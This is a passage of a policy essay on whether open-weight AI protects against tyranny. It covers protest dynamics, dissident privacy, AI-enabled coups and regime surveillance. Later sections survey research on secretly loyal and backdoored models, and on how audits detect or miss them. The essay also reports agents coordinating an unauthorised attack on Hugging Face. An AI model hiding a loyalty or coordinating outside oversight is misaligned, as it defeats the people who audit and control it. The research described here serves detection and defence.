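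Since people do revolt, many of them must have reasons that the selfish shopkeeper lacks. They join because their friends are joining, because they would be ashamed to stay at home, or because they think it is right. A government can motivate its soldiers more easily, because it can pay them and punish deserters.

### How one cautious person can end a revolt

The shopkeeper's risk also depends on how many others turn out, since the police can't arrest everybody in a large crowd. The sociologist Mark Granovetter based a theory on this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must join before that person does.

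In his example, 100 people are in a square. One will riot whatever the others do, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to a person who needs to see 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, the third joins them, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person breaks a window as before, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

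| Thresholds in the crowd | People who end up rioting |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, … 99 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, … 99 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, … 100 | 0 |
| 1 for everybody | 0 |

In the third row, the government has frightened each person just enough that they wait for one more person to riot before joining in. The fourth crowd comes from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020). Its members are much more willing to riot than Granovetter's, but no riot starts because nobody will go first.

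Granovetter's theory suggests that local AI, meaning a model that people run on hardware they control, could have a large effect even if it emboldened people only slightly. If it lowered everyone's threshold in the second crowd by one, the riot would grow from one person to 100. But if nobody in the crowd had a threshold between 1 and 10, the same change would leave the riot at one person. Nobody can observe the thresholds, so nobody can tell in advance which case applies.

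Macy and Evtushenko found that revolts may be less fragile than the example suggests. In their simulations, people behave a little unpredictably. In one version, a person who is waiting for two others but sees only one has about a 45% chance of joining anyway. With this much randomness, one missing person rarely stops the rest, and a revolt can start in a crowd that seemed to have too few instigators. However, the simulated rioters can drop out unharmed, while a real person who joins too early may be jailed the same day.

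People also hide what they think. Praising a dictator is safer than criticizing him, which can end a career, so many people who hate a government support it in public. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification. Macy and Evtushenko list it as one explanation for why the Iranian revolution and the Soviet collapse surprised almost everyone. Each opponent thinks they are nearly alone until a few people speak out, which encourages others to do the same. About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, East Germany, on 9 October 1989, and the police did not shoot. Two weeks later, roughly 300,000 people marched.

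A person can safely tell a local model what they think of the government, but their neighbours learn nothing from it. Even finding out that the neighbours agree may not be enough to make people protest. Suppose Anna will march only if Ben does, and Ben only if Anna does. If each secretly learns that the other hates the regime, Anna still can't be sure that Ben knows she hates it too, so she can't be sure he will come. A public meeting solves this problem because everyone there can see everyone else.

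### What the record of civil resistance shows

Civil resistance is organised unarmed action against a government, such as protests, strikes and refusal to cooperate. The political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared it with armed revolt in their influential 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, using 323 major campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most of these campaigns aimed to bring down a regime, end an occupation or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%.

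In "Why Civil Resistance Works", Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan argue that unarmed campaigns attract more people, and that shooting unarmed people often turns the public and the regime's own supporters against it. They acknowledge that their data may leave out campaigns that governments crushed at the start, which would make nonviolence look more successful than it is.

Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed this research, including the book that followed. They found that some results were misreported in ways that favoured the research's conclusion, and that others disappeared after modest changes to the statistical method. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, though they found no evidence that nonviolence backfires. The asymmetry argument depends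 less on whether unarmed campaigns do better than armed ones than on whether either can succeed without large numbers of people.

The best-known figure for how many people resistance takes is 3.5%. Chenoweth noticed that no government in the data had survived once 3.5% of the population took part in a campaign's largest event. An activist quoted in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) said this had become "kind of a golden rule". In a country of 50 million, 3.5% would be 1.75 million people.

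Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, warns that the figure describes past campaigns and doesn't guarantee that a movement will win if it gets that many people onto the street. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most successful movements never reached 3.5%. Organisation, momentum and leadership probably matter about as much as size, and they often explain how a movement became large. People may also come out in large numbers because a regime already looks weak, in which case the crowd is partly a sign of coming success rather than its cause.

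No fixed number of people brings down a regime, but even movements well below 3.5% of the population are large. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, reports that peak participation averaged 2.7% of the population in the 1990s and only 1.3% after 2010. In a country of 50 million, 1.3% is still 650,000 people. This supports the premise that overthrowing a tyranny takes many people, but they may not all need an AI model, since a few hundred organisers might use one on behalf of the rest.

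Success has also become rarer. The success rate of nonviolent revolutions reached 65% in the 1990s but fell below 34% after 2010, while the rate for violent ones fell to 8%. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, a page about the group that Chenoweth directs at Harvard, reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010.

Governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, but Chenoweth thinks changes in the movements themselves explain more of the decline. They have become smaller, and more than half now have a violent fringe, compared with about a third before 2010. They rely too much on demonstrations, when strikes and staying home from work can do more damage to a regime. They also organise through social media, which can gather a crowd at short notice but doesn't build an organisation able to plan, negotiate or keep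 going. Social media also makes surveillance easier.

### Which costs AI can lower

This decline is a reason to doubt that AI will rescue civil resistance, because it coincided with the last technology that made organising easier. That technology may not have caused the decline, and AI could help with some of the work that recent movements have neglected. In the Ash Center's *AI and Democracy Movements Project*, Chenoweth's group lists background research, mapping who holds power, predicting events and coaching in strategy as difficult or costly tasks that AI might take on. In a report on a December 2024 workshop, Chenoweth worries that movements are adopting AI too slowly and that regimes may be pulling further ahead as a result.

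The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), an American group that supports dissidents, gives the most concrete examples. In 2026 it began running training camps where activists learn to use personal agents, AI assistants that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026), HRF claims that activists can now create complex projects for ten or a hundred dollars that once cost ten thousand or more. HRF has worked with Srdja Popovic of Serbia and Leopoldo López of Venezuela, among others. Activists have built online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the government shuts down the internet.

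HRF thinks AI may help dissidents more than dictators. A dictator already has investigators, designers and public relations firms, while a dissident group usually has none, so the same tools add more to what the group can do. That is plausible for office work, but HRF's evidence covers how much activists produce, not whether any government changed its behaviour as a result. There is little other evidence. The Ash Center's *AI for Democracy Movements*, from April 2026, notes that much of the existing research is about how regimes use AI.

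Some of HRF's ideas also carry risks. It imagines a pro-democracy organisation in Turkey with twenty employees, whose AI would take in weekly reports, messages and transcripts of staff meetings, and could then write a report for donors in minutes. The police would want those records, and might get them all through a single raid or stolen password.

East Timor's struggle for independence from Indonesia shows which parts of resistance work AI could have made easier. Stephan and Chenoweth describe how the resistance leader Xanana Gusmão walked across the island in 1979, going from house to house to ask people whether they would keep fighting. Young activists later learned Indonesian, used Indonesian courts and studied at Indonesian universities to win allies there. In November 1991 Indonesian soldiers fired on a funeral procession and killed more than 200 people. A British film-maker recorded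 the massacre, and the footage caused outrage around the world. The East Timorese voted for independence in 1999.

A good model could have translated the activists' leaflets, helped with their legal arguments, and sorted and subtitled the film, but it could not have filmed the funeral or visited the houses. People told Gusmão they would keep fighting, presumably in part because he had fought too and was risking his life by asking. Chenoweth says in *The AI and Democracy Movements Workshop* that "people power is about people", even though movements have always adapted to new technology.

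Two studies of earlier protests help separate the barriers to protest that technology can lower from those it can't. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines whether VK, Russia's largest social network, brought people onto the streets in December 2011, after a disputed parliamentary election. A correlation between VK use and protests across cities wouldn't show that VK caused them, because cities with more VK users might also be richer or more rebellious.

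They got round this problem by looking at how VK first spread. Its founder, Pavel Durov, had studied in St Petersburg, and his fellow students were among the first users and spread it to their home towns. Some towns happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's years than a few years earlier or later, so they got VK sooner for reasons unrelated to politics. The researchers estimated that 10% more VK users in a city raised the chance of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%.

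The researchers conclude that VK did this mainly by making it easier to coordinate. Cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests. VK doesn't seem to have turned people against the government, since support for the government was higher where more people used VK, and fewer people there had said beforehand that they were ready to protest.

This supports the idea that technology can help with collective action, but it is weaker evidence that local AI can. VK helped because it connected people and let them see one another's plans. A model on a laptop doesn't connect its user to anyone, and the privacy that makes it safe for planning also keeps others from seeing the plan. Activists could use a local model to write a better messaging app, but people would still have to install the same app and trust it.

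The other study casts doubt on the assumption that people are more willing to protest when they expect others to. Cantoni, Yang, Yuchtman and Zhang (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, ran an experiment with university students in Hong Kong before the democracy march of 1 July 2016. They asked the students whether they planned to go and how many others they expected to go. The day before the march, they told a randomly chosen group how many of their fellow students planned to attend. Afterwards they asked who had gone.

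Students became less likely to go when they learned that more people were going than they had thought, and more likely to go when they learned that fewer were. They behaved like Olson's free riders, who leave a job to others when enough others seem to be doing it, not like the people in Granovetter's square.

The march was an annual event and fairly safe at the time, so the students didn't much need safety in numbers. Where police shoot at protesters, expecting a larger crowd might well encourage people to join. But the result means that even a perfect forecast, from AI or anyone else, could reduce turnout. A forecast could also raise turnout in some places and lower it in others, depending on whether people there are more afraid of protesting alone or more inclined to leave protesting to others.

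### Whether only open weights are safe for dissidents

Alex Gladstein, the Human Rights Foundation's chief strategy officer, makes a stronger claim for open models. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026), he argues that they are "the only way" a dissident can use AI without leaking information to the regime. He imagines a woman alone at her laptop, planning the next day's protest. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them, and a spy or dishonest employee can steal them. Closed models also generally require a bank card, which excludes billions of people. If she runs an open model on her laptop, she doesn't need a card or have to send her questions to a company.

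Gladstein then concedes that local AI is still at an early stage. Models small enough for a phone, he writes, are too weak to run the personal agents that activists need. The strongest open models need a rack of servers, while a good laptop can run models of intermediate strength. HRF said in July that the latest open models are all any activist needs, but this is true mainly of models that few activists could run at home.

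HRF's own activists therefore do private work with a cloud model that HRF's app has offered since May. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the cloud company can't read. The chip encrypts the data while working on it, and the user's device can check which program is running before it sends anything. HRF compares this to the messaging service Signal, whose servers pass on messages without being able to read them. For each task, activists choose between this private model and a more capable one from Anthropic or OpenAI.

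People can use AI privately without running it at home. In principle, the model doesn't have to be open either, because a closed provider could run its own model in a sealed environment. Zuckerberg has promised a private mode of this kind for Meta's service. If privacy were all that dissidents needed, running an open model at home would not be their only option.

| How the dissident uses AI | Who could read the questions | Who could cut the dissident off |
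|---|---|---|
| Closed model, ordinary service | The provider, and anyone it obeys or who breaks into its systems | The provider or its government |
| Closed model, sealed environment | Nobody else, if the seal holds | The provider or its government |
| Open model, sealed environment | Nobody else, if the seal holds | The host, but another host can run the same model |
| Open model on a laptop | Nobody else, unless they seize or hack the laptop | Nobody, once the model is on the laptop |

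The last column gives a better argument for open weights than the middle one. In June 2026 an order from Washington made two leading closed models unavailable within hours, and sealing them would not have prevented this. An independent host, such as a human rights group, also needs a model's weights to offer it privately, and in practice that usually means using an open model. HRF allows for this in its July article, which says that activists need open models to become standard, or at least to become widely available in confidential computing.

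The history of VK supports Gladstein's suspicion of companies, because it shows that a service that protects its users can change owners. Durov said in 2014 that he had refused to give the Russian security service data about the organisers of protests in Ukraine, and he lost control of the company that year.

Neither kind of private AI is completely safe. A sealed environment is secure only if the chip's manufacturer made no mistakes, and the dissident's internet provider can still see that she is connecting to it. Running the model at home avoids both problems, but it doesn't protect her if the police take the laptop or have already installed spyware on it. An agent that searches the web or sends email also reveals some of what it is doing, wherever the model runs.

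Governments can block downloads of open models, although Gladstein writes that no one can stop people from downloading one from a site such as Hugging Face. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023. By Gladstein's own account, Nvidia has acquired the company, so the main library of open models now belongs to a business that must obey American law. But once a model is in a country, the government can't easily stop people from copying it, because they can pass it on by hand.

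### If the ruler no longer needs soldiers

Even if local AI becomes good enough and movements learn to use it well, it may still fail to protect people, because civil resistance works largely by winning over those who carry out the regime's orders. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused to shoot at the crowds. In South Africa, strikes and boycotts led many white business owners to turn against apartheid. If AI systems carry out the regime's orders instead, as in the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, protesters will have fewer people to win over.

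Stephan and Chenoweth's data suggest that large-scale defections by the security forces multiply a nonviolent campaign's odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by 46. If campaigns without defections succeeded once for every two failures, campaigns with them would succeed 23 times for every failure.

The exact figure isn't very reliable. It comes from only 94 campaigns, and the factor was 4.4 across all campaigns that met violent repression, including armed ones. Stephan and Chenoweth also caution that their data can't establish cause and effect because they don't record the order of events. Some soldiers probably change sides because they see that the regime is about to fall.

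Soldiers or police defected in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without such defections. This is the best evidence against the objection, but the measure leaves out civil servants, which weakens it. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that in many of the revolutions of 1989, civil servants changed sides even where the security forces did not. AI may well replace clerks and officials sooner than soldiers, since today's models do office work much better than they control a street.

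A ruler who needs fewer people faces fewer possible refusals. Suppose a crackdown fails if any one commander refuses the order, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. With 20 commanders, the chance that at least one refuses is 88%. If AI lets the ruler manage with two, that chance falls to 19%, and the ruler can choose the two most loyal. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but a ruler can also watch two commanders more closely than 20.

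An open-weight model on a dissident's laptop might help her work out which officials are wavering or write an appeal in the soldiers' own language, but it can't persuade a military AI system to disobey. The limits on military AI that Davidson and his co-authors propose would help more, because they would keep several people in a position to refuse orders.

Protesters would keep some power for as long as the regime needed their work. In February 2020, hospital staff in Hong Kong went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China to keep out the coronavirus, and it closed all but three of the crossings. Chenoweth cites this as an example of what essential workers can achieve by refusing to cooperate. The strikers didn't have to win over any police, but they had leverage only because the city couldn't run its hospitals without them.

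## Whether one or a few capable defenders are enough

The fifth premise of the asymmetry argument is that open models protect against tyranny only if many people use them in a coordinated way. That premise is false if a few capable defenders can provide the protection. Mass protest is usually a late defence against tyranny. Much earlier, an auditor might discover that a military AI system is secretly loyal to one general, or officials might refuse to carry out an illegal order.

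### Exposing, refusing and fighting

Defenders have at least three tasks, and their efforts combine differently in each.

| Task | Rule | Who might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing a plot or a hidden loyalty | Best shot | One auditor, journalist or rival laboratory |
| Refusing to cooperate | Threshold | A few people in key posts, or millions of workers |
| Matching force with force | Sum | Any group whose combined resources rival the plotters' |

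One guard was enough to expose the Watergate burglary, but forcing President Richard Nixon from office over the scandal took many other people. In June 1972 Frank Wills, a night guard at the Watergate building in Washington, noticed tape over a door lock and called the police, who arrested five burglars in the Democratic Party's offices. Nixon still won 49 of the 50 states that November. He resigned in August 1974, after the Supreme Court had ordered him to hand over recordings of his White House conversations and his party's leaders in Congress had told him they couldn't save him.

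Sometimes those other people can't or won't act. In January 2021 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny's organisation published a film about a vast palace that it said businessmen had paid for on Vladimir Putin's behalf. The film had more than 100 million views within two weeks. Thousands of people protested and the police detained thousands, but Putin stayed in power and Navalny died in prison in 2024.

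Other rulers take power so openly that there is little to expose. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, gives two examples in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez won an election with a mandate for reform, and checks on the government disappeared over the next 10 to 20 years. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán pressured the media and changed the electoral system.

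Refusal to cooperate can stop a seizure of power that everybody knows about. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Millions of workers went on strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank wouldn't give him money. He gave up after four days. On the podcast AXRP, Davidson mentions a similar case in Ghana, where military rulers handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with them. He adds that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refuse.

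One person can sometimes persuade enough others to refuse to support a coup. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. A tenth of the army can succeed if the rest believe that everyone else has accepted the new leader. Soldiers' wish to be on the winning side can also defeat a coup. In February 1981, after armed officers stormed Spain's parliament, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and condemned them, and the coup collapsed within a day. He could do this because the army was willing to listen to him, and a robot army might not be. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10% of a robot army were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

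The outcome of a conflict depends on each side's total force, but better technology can make up for smaller numbers. Davidson's example is the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, where a small English army with longbows beat a larger French one. A few defenders could match a government if they had much better AI, but with public models they would normally have worse AI than the government, and less of it.

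A secret plot fails only if somebody exposes it and enough people then act. If the chance of exposure is 90% and the chance of an adequate response after exposure is 20%, the plot has an 18% chance of failing. Better auditing that raised the chance of exposure to 99% would increase the chance of failure to only about 20%, while doubling the chance of an adequate response would increase it to 36%.

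So the fifth premise is too strong. A few people with good models may be able to expose a plot, and the people who then refuse to cooperate don't need models. But stopping a tyrant still usually takes many people.

### Davidson's case for a few projects and selected users

Davidson thinks a small number of capable defenders would provide most of the protection. He opposes putting all advanced AI development into a single project, because all its models might share the same secret loyalty and nobody outside would have a comparable model to check them with. He argues that even a second project would provide an independent check. He would like two or three projects, and says his argument doesn't support having ten or publishing the weights of superhuman AI.

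A simple calculation supports him. Suppose each rival project has an independent 60% chance of finding a secret loyalty in another project's model. With two projects, the chance that a rival finds it is 60%. With three, it is 84%, and with ten it is more than 99.9%. Most of the improvement comes from the first two rivals, and every extra project also adds a group of insiders who might try to seize power.

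The calculation assumes that the rivals can examine each other's models and don't all miss the same things. It also assumes that nobody can silence them all at once, which is doubtful when they answer to one government. Davidson therefore welcomes Britain's plans for its own computing power as insurance against a seizure of power in the United States. If several countries built a model together, he would want each to store a copy of the weights.

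He would also share access to AI, deciding separately for each capability who gets it. For political strategy, he suggests giving the best models to 100 employees of the company, 100 members of each party in Congress, and people in the executive, the intelligence services and the courts. The armed forces, other parts of government, several teams inside the company and some other key organisations could get the hacking capabilities. Nobody would get help with biological weapons. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that some of these institutions are powerful enough today to insist on access, but might not be later.

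Despite this plan, Davidson sympathises with open-source advocates. He thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too keen on restrictions and that early fears about publishing OpenAI's GPT-2 were misguided. If developers can be very confident that a model won't cause an irreversible catastrophe, he would publish it by default, because more people would benefit, control would be less concentrated and safety research would improve. He says research might have gained enormously if OpenAI had published GPT-4 from the start. But if there is even a small risk of such a catastrophe, he favours going very slowly.

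### If a few are enough, why give the weights to everyone?

If one auditor or a few institutions can protect everyone, the asymmetry argument's premise that protection takes many users is false. But supporters of open weights also lose one of their main reasons for giving the model to everybody, because those few could have access without a public release.

Suppose Davidson's list comes to 1,000 people, and each has a 1 in 100 million chance per year of causing mass harm, as in the middle row of the earlier table. Their combined risk is about 1 in 100,000 per year, compared with 1 in 100 for a million holders. The real difference is probably larger, because the 1,000 would use a service that could block questions about viruses. If the 1,000 protected the public as well as a million holders would, targeted access would clearly be better.

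The best reply is that somebody has to choose the 1,000. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez argue that outside access isn't fully impartial if the leading laboratories decide which researchers get it, what they may study and when it ends. A government can choose badly too. A president who wanted to stay in power illegally could put loyal people in charge of the agencies with access, or find a security reason to cut off the others. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, even the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos.

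An investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face shows that a few outside experts can be useful, but also that they depend on a company's permission. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents had coordinated the attack on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. These three people could investigate this for everybody, without the public having the models' weights. But OpenAI had to let them in, and a company whose leaders were planning a coup probably wouldn't. OpenAI also redacted some of what they wrote, though they say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

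Suppose a country relies on three approved defenders, and each has an independent 30% chance of failing when needed. The chance that all three fail is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that a single order disables all of them. The chance of having no working defender rises to 22%, and approving ten defenders instead of three would lower it only to 20%. A defender who needs no approval could help much more than another approved one, because the order wouldn't disable that person's copy of a model.

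Public weights therefore matter more because nobody can choose who the defenders are than because they create millions of them. This is a good argument for keeping some capable models public, but it doesn't show how capable they need to be. It also covers only existing copies, since the next open model needs a developer willing to publish it and a government willing to allow that.

Asawa and Gonzalez want independent, non-profit institutions, much like Konwinski's research commons, that would share what they learn without always publishing weights. They compare these institutions to the independent scientists and regulators who understood nuclear weapons well enough to challenge government policy, even though the designs stayed secret. Permanent funding from governments, companies and philanthropists might protect the researchers if they displeased one company, but they would still depend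 on their funders as much as Konwinski's commons would.

### What defenders can do with an older model and fewer chips

A defender who needs nobody's permission will usually have an older model and far less computing power than a government or a leading laboratory. Davidson notes that reasoning models make this inequality worse, because they give better answers when they use more computing power on a question. Equal access to a model is therefore not enough. A member of Congress with an ordinary subscription might get much weaker advice than a president with a data centre, even if both use the same model.

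He estimates that the computing power a company uses to develop superhuman AI could run hundreds of millions of copies of it. A leader who secretly took 1% of that power would have the equivalent of at least a million brilliant people planning how to seize control.

Suppose a laboratory has a million chips and each chip can run 100 copies. The plotter's 1% is then 10,000 chips, which can run a million copies. A newspaper that could afford 64 chips, the minimum Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, could run 6,400 copies at the same rate. The plotter would have about 156 times as many copies, and each would probably be more capable.

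How much this matters depends on the task. Refusing an order takes no computing power, but the newspaper would almost certainly lose a contest of force or political strategy. For an investigation, 6,400 investigators are far more than any newspaper has ever employed, and they might need to find only one suspicious contract. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, an open model weaker than the attackers was good enough to analyse what they had done.

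An older model may have an advantage as an auditor, because someone who corrupted a new model couldn't have corrupted copies that the public already had. If a secret loyalty has passed from one generation of models to the next, auditors who use one of those models to check another might not find it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that governments buy AI from several companies and get their evaluation tools from sources independent of the systems being evaluated. Open models published before the suspected plot would be one such source.

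A less capable auditor may not understand what a more capable model is doing. Davidson acknowledges this problem for AIs that monitor other AIs, and it gets worse as the gap in capability grows. Legislators could reduce the gap by paying for computing power for courts, opposition parties and independent auditors, but the government in power would presumably control much of that budget.

### Whether inspecting the weights can reveal a secret loyalty

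*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny might deal with loyalties a developer declares openly, but that secret ones call for technical detection methods.

Outsiders can sometimes notice suspicious behaviour without access to the weights. In July 2025 they found that Grok 4, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said it had not intended this. A deliberate loyalty would be harder to spot, particularly if it affected the model's behaviour only in rare situations. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small experimental models with narrow loyalties. Audits without access to the weights rarely detected these loyalties, although auditors did better when they knew whom the model served.

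Inspecting a model's weights works best against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular phrase or situation. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. It gets the model to repeat fragments of those examples, looks for recurring phrases, and tests whether they change the model's internal behaviour in ways characteristic of a backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response and flagged none of 13 clean models.

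This is impressive, but the largest model in the test had 14 billion parameters, and the largest open models are about 200 times as big. The test also included only 13 clean models, which is too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

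An auditor can use a method from the University of Bonn without knowing what kind of behaviour to look for. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for large differences in that activity. They tested this on a model trained to quote the villain Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. The prompts that triggered the quotation stood out very strongly, and related ones stood out a little, which would give an auditor a clue. The method also found political censorship in small Chinese models.

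Haselhorst and his colleagues report that an attacker who knew their method could not evade it without weakening the hidden behaviour. Other methods are easier to evade. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases without running the suspect model. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had prepared for it.

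Access to the weights doesn't always help an auditor. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. It used another AI to write the openings of many different texts, which the model then continued outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse, and on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess, the investigator was slightly less successful with these tools than with conversation alone.

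The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, so a stronger one would probably find more. Many auditors would also find more than one. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22%. If that were every auditor's independent chance of success, ten auditors would have a 92% chance of finding the behaviour. But adding auditors won't help if a model hides something that none of their methods can detect.

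A contest run by the trading firm Jane Street in early 2026 shows both the benefit and the limit of having many auditors. The organisers planted hidden behaviours in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and in a much smaller practice model. Contestants had the complete weights as well as online access (zxsimon, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*). *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, reports that about 15 people solved the practice model and three fully solved the first large one, but nobody fully solved the other two.

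Another contestant made progress by inspecting the weights after prompting had failed, but notes in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* that an average user couldn't run such large models. Planting the behaviours apparently took 20,000 hours of chip time. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, that would cost $60,000, which is trivial for a government.

Several contestants also reported suspicious behaviour that turned out to be unrelated to the planted triggers. A single auditor can start a false scandal as well as expose a real plot. If 100 auditors each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly accusing a clean model, the chance of at least one false accusation is 99.4%. Public weights help here because anyone with the hardware can repeat the test and find out whether the accuser is right.

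These methods mostly look for something simpler than the loyalty Davidson fears. In an ordinary backdoor, the attacker chooses both the trigger and the model's response in advance, as *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains. A sophisticated loyal model would judge for itself when and how to help its master, so there might be no fixed trigger phrase to find. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think current models lack the intelligence and agency for this but may soon have them. They also call model-auditing methods significantly underdeveloped.

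Even a perfect inspection would cover only the weights the auditor received. A plotter could publish a clean model and give the army a different one, or replace the model after it had passed the test. Davidson therefore wants strong computer security inside the companies, and thinks the most promising check may be to watch how developers collect training data and write training code. Published weights don't reveal the data or the code. Inspectors could confirm that the file on the army's machines was the one they had tested, but only with the army's permission.

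## Authoritarian governments as users of open models

A secret police force can download an open-weight model as easily as a dissident can, and will probably find it easier to use. It already has staff, a chain of command, computers, and the legal power to demand people's messages and phone records. One official can decide to adopt the model, and thousands of employees will then use it as part of their job. The regime therefore has little trouble with coordination, which the asymmetry argument treats as the great weakness of resistance.

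Suppose the 20 million people in a country write 200 million short messages a day on platforms that the government can read. A censor who spends five seconds on each message can read 5,760 in an eight-hour shift, so reading them all would take about 35,000 censors. At 50 tokens each, the messages total 10 billion tokens a day. A server running an open model at 100,000 tokens a second can process 8.6 billion a day, so two servers could do the work. A dissident could run the same model but would not have access to the messages.

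The police would still need some people to check the model's alarms, because it makes mistakes. Suppose it reads 200 million messages a day, of which one in 10,000 is about organising a protest, and it catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 18,000 real plans a day and about two million harmless messages. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right, which makes them a very poor basis for deciding whom to arrest. A regime that only wants to delete messages may not care about the false alarms.

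### What governments have done with open models

Most well-documented cases come from China, and many are research papers or tenders (public invitations to bid for a contract) rather than systems in use.

The first case to attract wide attention was ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work. In the Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported that six researchers had built it on Meta's open-weight Llama 2 13B. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them part of the Chinese army's leading research body. They used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which a Meta vice president called a "drop in the ocean", and did not say whether ChatBIT had been put into service. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could do little to enforce them. Other Chinese papers described using Llama to develop electronic-warfare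 strategies and to help police analyse large amounts of data.

In early 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who were working on a tool for monitoring foreign social media. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), the users claimed in their sales pitch that the tool would find calls for demonstrations about human rights in China and report them to the Chinese authorities. The model named most often in the code was Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model small enough to run on a good laptop. OpenAI saw the code only because one user had asked ChatGPT to debug it, and could not tell whether anyone had deployed the tool.

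Chinese institutions had less need of Llama after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement notices over six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. These are a tiny share of the roughly 4.5 million notices that the website they studied posts in six months, at about 25,000 a day, though armies don't usually advertise their most sensitive purchases. Reuters counted about a dozen army-linked tenders that mentioned DeepSeek in 2025, according to Taiwan News. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* cites a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

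The Taipei Times (2025) reported that in November 2024 the Chinese army invited bids for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives. The tender shows that the army wanted these robots, but Reuters could not find out whether anyone had supplied them.

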